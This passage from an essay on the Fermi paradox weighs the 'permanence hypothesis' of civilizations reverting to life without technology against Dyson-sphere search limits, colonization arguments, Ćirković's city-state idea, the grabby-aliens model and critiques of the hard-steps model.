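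The original search team had judged that background galaxies could explain only a few of the candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues trace the mistake to a calculation that counted only the roughly 200,000 stars WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. Some of those stars may have been detectable only because a galaxy lay behind them. Zackrisson and colleagues now think it entirely possible that dusty galaxies explain all of the original candidates.

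### How much has anyone searched?

Even if every candidate is false, many stars in the Galaxy could have Dyson spheres of this kind. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses a standard rule for searches that find nothing, which puts the true share below 3 divided by the number of objects searched, with 95% confidence. For 5 million stars, that is about one star in 1.7 million. Pinault and colleagues' figures imply roughly 300 billion stars in the Galaxy, so up to 180,000 of them could have such spheres. The real limit is higher, because the rule assumes that the search would have noticed a sphere around any of the 5 million stars.

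If each civilization built one sphere and it stayed visible for a billion years, 180,000 visible spheres would mean about 1.7 million civilizations over the Galaxy's history. The limit of nine civilizations in the earlier illustration applies only if astronomers have searched the whole Galaxy and found no spheres. The artefact objection is stronger against species that build around many stars, as Schroeder's starfarers might. If each such species built 100,000 spheres, the same search would be consistent with only one or two of them at a time.

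In a review of Ćirković's book *The Great Silence*, Wright (2018), an astronomer who later worked on the Hephaistos follow-up, similarly questions Ćirković's assumptions that some old civilizations would by now dominate the Galaxy's energy use and that we could hardly have missed them. Wright argues that near-complete Dyson spheres may be rare for economic, engineering and physical reasons, and that even in radio, where most of the effort has gone, the search has hardly begun. The collisions Lacki describes are one such physical reason. But the Hephaistos search also looked for partial spheres, so the rarity of near-complete ones would not by itself explain why it found nothing.

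If astronomers have searched as little as Wright argues, the failure to find artefacts is weak evidence against the reversion that the permanence hypothesis proposes. But the Galaxy may then not be silent, which would leave less for the hypothesis to explain.

Searches of other galaxies set tighter limits, though only on civilizations that use a large share of a whole galaxy's starlight. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026) describes another search, of about 20,000 nearby galaxies, which set an upper limit of 1.7–2.9% on the share of starlight captured, depending on the temperature of the waste heat. That search's method cannot identify a candidate, because dust produces the same kind of glow as waste heat. The Ĝ search instead models each galaxy's stars, gas and dust together. Dust that glows in the infrared should also redden a galaxy's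 visible light, whereas waste heat need not. The Ĝ method can detect civilizations that use as little as 4–5% of their galaxy's starlight.

An absence of galaxy-wide engineering is what the permanence hypothesis predicts, but it would also be expected if nobody ever reaches that stage.

### Technology that looks like nature

Schroeder later favoured his other idea, that advanced technology becomes indistinguishable from nature. His essay *The Deepening Paradox*, quoted in The Technium's *Undetectable Technology*, argues that machines will become more efficient until they are close to equilibrium with their surroundings. SETI looks for waste heat, light and signals, so it would not detect successful civilizations if they produced no waste.

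Centauri Dreams asks whether a civilization without waste heat would have to be manipulating the laws of thermodynamics. It would if it used much energy. Efficiency lets a civilization do more with each unit of energy, but the energy still ends up as heat, so a swarm that captures a tenth of a star's light must give off about the same amount of energy as heat. A civilization could hide only by using little energy or by giving off its heat at temperatures too low for instruments like WISE to detect. Schroeder's proposal therefore works best for civilizations that stay small, and greater efficiency does not guarantee that they will.

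Ćirković reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Post-postbiological evolution?* (2018). He argues that postbiological evolution, which many writers treat as the last stage, will reverse in many of the futures where it occurs, with culture merging back into the natural universe until nobody can tell its products from the environment. The result would look like reversion, except that the products of culture would still exist.

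Infrared searches can't easily distinguish these ideas from the permanence hypothesis. If civilizations waste energy for a million years, the visibility calculation gives a limit of 9,300 whether they then learn to blend in or forget how to build.

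## Expansion, restraint and grabby aliens

The limit of 9,300 civilizations holds only if every one of them disappears. A single civilization that lasted and kept expanding could fill the Galaxy, so an explanation of the silence has to apply to almost every civilization.

### One exception is enough

The astrophysicist Michael Hart made this argument in 1975. He imagined ships travelling to the nearest stars at a tenth of the speed of light and founding colonies, which would then send out ships of their own. Without pauses between trips, the ships would cross most of the Galaxy within 650,000 years. Since nobody has arrived, Hart concluded that the Galaxy probably has no other civilizations. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the argument by replacing the colonists with probes that copy themselves from local materials.

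Such probes might need little energy to launch. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a large power station generates in half a day. The probe could cross the Galaxy in about 10 million years.

If 9,300 civilizations have existed, each one's chance of escaping reversion and expanding must be below 1 in 9,300, or we should expect at least one exception. For a 95% probability of no exceptions, each civilization's chance must be below about 1 in 180,000.

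Whether reversion could be that reliable depends on how much civilizations vary. If decline is equally likely at any moment and the technological phase lasts 1 million years on average, a civilization has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting the 10 million years needed to colonize the Galaxy. Among 9,300 civilizations, an average of 0.4 would last that long. If the phase instead lasts 5 million years on average, the chance rises to about one in seven. The visibility calculation allows 1,860 civilizations with this longer average, and about 250 of them would last long enough. At Hart's speed, about half of all civilizations would cross the Galaxy before they declined, even with the 1-million-year average.

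The permanence hypothesis therefore works only if technological phases are short compared with the time needed to cross the Galaxy, or if they all last about equally long. Natural selection gives little reason to expect similar durations everywhere.

### A law or a custom

Ćirković calls the demand that an explanation cover every case "non-exclusivity", which he defines in *Fermi's Paradox* as a preference for explanations that need few independent local causes. A gamma-ray burst meets this standard well because one event could sterilize many planets, whereas nuclear war would require thousands of unconnected societies to all destroy themselves. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, applies the term "monocultural fallacy", introduced by Jason Wright and colleagues in 2014, to explanations that need every civilization to make the same choice.

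The permanence hypothesis is a stronger explanation than any based on shared customs, because natural selection acts wherever organisms reproduce with inherited variation, whatever they believe and whether or not they know of one another. But reversion would have to happen separately thousands of times, so it is less like a gamma-ray burst, which is a single event, than it first appears.

In the same review, Ćirković sorts explanations by the assumption they reject. He places the permanence hypothesis, as the "rare mind" version, among the Rare Earth solutions, which violate Copernicanism by treating planets with complex life as exceptional. The hypothesis fits this group awkwardly because it makes two Copernican assumptions, that intelligence arises often and that humanity will meet the same fate as other intelligent species. On this hypothesis, we are unusual only in living during a brief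 technological phase. But only a species in that phase can ask where the others are, and Ćirković says that Copernicanism works best when combined with such selection effects.

In a 2020 review of Ćirković's book *The Great Silence*, Hepçağlayan, Watkins and Powell argued that no plausible solution can satisfy all of his requirements, which suggests that he should revise them. Their appendix lists 37 hypotheses and the requirements each one fails. The permanence hypothesis fails only Copernicanism, while the zoo hypothesis, in which aliens deliberately leave us alone, fails both realism and non-exclusivity.

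Ćirković conceded much of this in 2009, when he wrote that nobody had yet found a solution that met every requirement. If every solution fails at least one requirement, a single failure is a poor reason to reject any of them. The requirements can still help rank the solutions, but the ranking depends on how much weight each requirement gets. Ćirković would rather give up gradualism, the assumption that slow and familiar processes shaped the past, than Copernicanism.

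### Civilizations that stop expanding

The explanation Ćirković preferred to develop himself keeps civilizations alive. Ćirković and Bradbury (2006), in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, start from the physics of computing. The greatest amount of information, in bits, that a computer can process with energy *E* at temperature *T* is

*I* = *E* / (*k* *T* ln 2)

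where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Halving the temperature doubles the computing a civilization gets from the same energy. Starlight warms everything in the Galaxy, and it weakens with distance from the centre. In the outermost regions, the efficiency of computing should rise with the square root of that distance, until the faint background radiation left over from the Big Bang sets a limit of about 2.7 kelvin.

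Advanced civilizations should therefore move outwards until the shortage of matter outweighs the benefit of the cold. They would be compact and probably consist of machines. Most of the argument relies on known physics, but the authors admit that one assumption is especially controversial, namely that all such civilizations will try to process information as efficiently as possible. They mention *Permanence* because the novel imagines life around cold, dim stars, and call Schroeder's answer to Fermi "unrelated" to their own.

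*Against the Empire* (Ćirković 2008) extends the case against expansion. Ćirković contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads among the stars, with a "city-state", which stays around its home star and perhaps a few neighbouring ones and becomes more efficient. He argues mainly that the urge to spread comes from biology, so beings without genes, children or competitors for food would lack it. He complains that futurists who expect humans to become machines still give those machines Darwinian goals.

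He adds that delays in communication make large civilizations inefficient, that colonists would destroy other biospheres, and that the forces needed for conquest could turn on their own citizens. A dying star would not force anyone to leave either, because nuclear fusion converts less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and the gravity of the remnant could supply at least ten times as much. He also notes that city-states have been far more common than empires in human history, but he counts this among his weakest arguments.

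On this view, most of the worry about a Great Filter is misplaced, because the empty sky shows only that interstellar empires are rare, and an intelligent species can do well without founding one.

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) reach a similar conclusion from ecology in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*. They object that Hart's calculation assumes exponential growth, which human societies have often failed to sustain. A civilization that grows fast must eventually slow down or collapse. If it slows down early enough, it may not have reached us yet. If it collapses, whether on one planet or across a whole galaxy, it may leave survivors, as Easter Island's society is believed to have done.

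| Idea | What survives | Why expansion stops | What should be visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence hypothesis | Descendants without technology | They replace the spacefarers | Artefacts, while they last |
| Migration to the outer Galaxy | A compact civilization, probably of machines | Cold regions suit computing, and scattering brings no benefit | Cold, faint sources far from the centre |
| City-state | A compact civilization near its home star | The motive fades and the costs are high | Little wasted energy, perhaps small probes |
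| Sustainability, with slow growth | A technological civilization | Fast growth would exhaust its resources | Radio signals or small probes |
| Sustainability, with collapse | A smaller population, or nobody | Fast growth has exhausted its resources | Ruins, automatic transmitters, or a living planet's atmosphere |

Collapse comes closest to the permanence hypothesis, since both can leave living descendants and machines that no longer work. But survivors of a collapse have lost their resources and might recover, whereas the descendants in the permanence hypothesis have reverted to life without technology and are better off that way.

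All the other ideas in the table are weaker on non-exclusivity. Ćirković accepts in *Fermi's Paradox* that migration "modestly violates" it, and he makes the same objection to the sustainability solution. A preference for efficiency would have to be universal, and the physics of computing does not guarantee that anyone will care about efficiency.

A universal limit on technology would make it unnecessary to assume a shared preference. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) proposes such a limit as a deliberately unexciting explanation, in which civilizations would have fewer detectable works and less reason to explore. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) rejects a universal limit as contrived. That objection does not apply directly to the permanence hypothesis, in which a species may travel between the stars for millions of years before it declines.

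### Which descendants does selection favour?

In the permanence hypothesis, natural selection continues forever and eventually removes technology, whereas in the city-state model technology ends natural selection and, with it, the urge to expand. The two could describe different civilizations, but not the same one.

Expansionists reject both conclusions. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) builds on Hanson's earlier argument that colonizers, even if few at first, will outnumber those who stay at home. It adds that individual motives hardly matter, because repeated expansion favours any behaviour that encourages more expansion. The same would apply to machines that copy themselves with variations.

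This is a strong reply to the city-state model, which works only if the urge to expand disappears almost everywhere. It also exposes a gap in the permanence hypothesis. If each technological world founds two others before it reverts, the number of such worlds doubles with every generation of colonies, even though each one eventually loses its technology. Reversion can stop the expansion only if the average world founds fewer than one other. Schroeder's spacefarers can easily retake a lost planet, so their worlds should have no trouble averaging at least one.

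Selection between civilizations might also work against expansion. Kent (2011) suggests in *Too Damned Quiet?* that it may eliminate species that advertise themselves, leaving the discreet ones. But whatever eliminates them would need to operate across the Galaxy without becoming conspicuous itself.

### The grabby-aliens model

Hanson and colleagues turned the expansionist argument into a statistical model with three parameters. Their "grabby" civilizations expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy, prevent civilizations like ours from arising there, and die out only if another grabby civilization displaces them. Quiet civilizations do not expand in this way.

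The first describes how quickly the chance of a civilization appearing rises with time. It comes from the "hard steps" model that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. A hard step is an evolutionary change that would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If life must complete *n* such steps, its chance of finishing within a time *T* is proportional to *Tⁿ*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance.

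Hanson and colleagues estimate *n* from the spacing of hard steps, which should be even on average if all the steps are completed in time. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total, so *e* steps should leave average gaps of 5.4/(*e* + 1) billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which implies 3.9 steps, while life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which implies 12.5. After allowing for other factors, such as steps that took place before Earth formed, they treat 3 to 12 as plausible and use 6 as a middle value in their model.

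The second parameter sets how often grabby civilizations appear. Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about 10 million years, and that our position in space and time is not unusual. The present date is then like a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations begin. This gives the rate to within about a factor of two, although the estimate relies on that single date.

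The third is the speed of expansion. According to the model, grabby civilizations should already control a large part of the universe. If they expanded slowly, we should see enormous altered regions in the sky. If they expand at nearly the speed of light, their light arrives only shortly before they do, so they have already occupied most of the places from which they could be seen. Since we see no such regions, Hanson and colleagues infer that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

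The argument for grabby civilizations is based on how early humanity appeared. About 95% of stars will outlive the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long. Combined with the hard-steps formula, this implies that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless *n* is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby civilizations would explain why we are so early, because they would soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. In the model, they control an estimated 40–50% of the universe now, and our descendants could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

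The model also restricts the number of quiet civilizations. With *n* at 6, we should expect at least one quiet civilization to have existed earlier in our Galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 of them for every grabby one. For us to expect one to be active there now, the ratio must exceed 10 million, assuming quiet civilizations last a million years each. Both ratios assume that grabby civilizations expand at the speed of light. At half that speed, the first ratio falls by a factor of eight and the second by a factor of four.

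### Where reversion would enter

Hanson and colleagues deliberately say little about what quiet civilizations are like, so applying their model to reversion is an inference that goes beyond their paper. A species that reverts before it expands counts as quiet, so the permanence hypothesis is one possible reason for a high ratio of quiet to grabby civilizations. The ratio rises in proportion to the number of quiet civilizations, and 9,300 of them in our Galaxy's past would require about 93 million for every grabby one, or 12 million if grabby civilizations expand at half the speed of light. This limit is far stricter than the earlier one of 1 in 9,300 because exceptions in other galaxies now count as well.

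A civilization that expanded and then reverted to life without tools would break the rule that grabby civilizations never die out. Suppose its frontier moved at half the speed of light and each settled region kept its technology for 5 million years. The active civilization would then form a shell about 2.5 million light years thick, roughly the distance to the Andromeda galaxy, around a growing interior where the settlers' descendants lived without tools. The shell would be as conspicuous as any other grabby civilization. The interior would contain abandoned structures until they decayed, and its planets would have life that originated elsewhere.

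Earth shows no sign of having been settled by colonists who later declined. All known life here descends from a single common ancestor, so we know of no separate line left by colonists. If new civilizations could evolve where settlers had declined, the grabby aliens model would also no longer explain why humanity appeared so early, because civilizations could still arise later in those regions.

### Doubts about the hard steps

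In 2021 Hanson and colleagues knew of no published criticism of the idea that some hard steps had occurred. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues argued that there may have been none. Carter inferred hard steps because humans appeared when the Sun was about halfway through its life, and he could think of no reason for such a delay if intelligence evolves easily. Mills and colleagues answer that Earth was not suitable for humans any earlier. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88%. The atmosphere has reliably met these conditions only for the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of Earth's history.

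Carter's followers also argue that a step must be improbable if it happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that the first lineage to succeed may have kept others out, or that the others died out without leaving a trace. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures only 90–140 million years ago, separately from the ancient merger with bacteria that gave plants and algae theirs. Until biologists recognized this, the ancient merger had seemed to be the only one. *Paulinella* has just three known photosynthetic species, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that a second merger had happened.

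Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and telescopes could help decide between it and their alternative. If oxygen-releasing photosynthesis was a hard step, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be rare on Earth-like planets.

Without hard steps, humanity's early appearance would be less surprising, but it might still be a puzzle. Hanson and colleagues find that if planets of small stars are as suitable for life as others and stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we are among the earliest 1% whatever the values of the other parameters. The permanence hypothesis requires intelligence to arise often, which is more plausible without hard steps, but every additional civilization is another chance for an exception to the hypothesis.

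Kipping shows how demanding this becomes even without hard steps. In his model, self-spreading technology starts at random in different galaxies and makes every galaxy it reaches unsuitable for observers like us. Technology that spreads at a tenth of the speed of light and could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang would have filled half the universe by now if it had started in more than about one galaxy in a million. If every galaxy had produced 9,300 civilizations, one exception in 9.3 billion civilizations would be enough to fill that half.

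Kipping, like Hanson and colleagues, assumes that the change is permanent. Reversion could undo it if the technology declined along with its makers, but self-copying probes could keep spreading after the species that launched them forgot how to build them.

The models also differ on whether expansion should be visible to us. Ivliev expects it to be quiet, with small probes and little waste, because a cautious civilization would spread to protect itself and its knowledge and would not need to capture all of a star's light. Hanson and colleagues allow for changes too subtle for us to have noticed. In that case, we can't infer the speed of expansion from the empty sky, and astronomers could look for faint circular borders where altered space begins.
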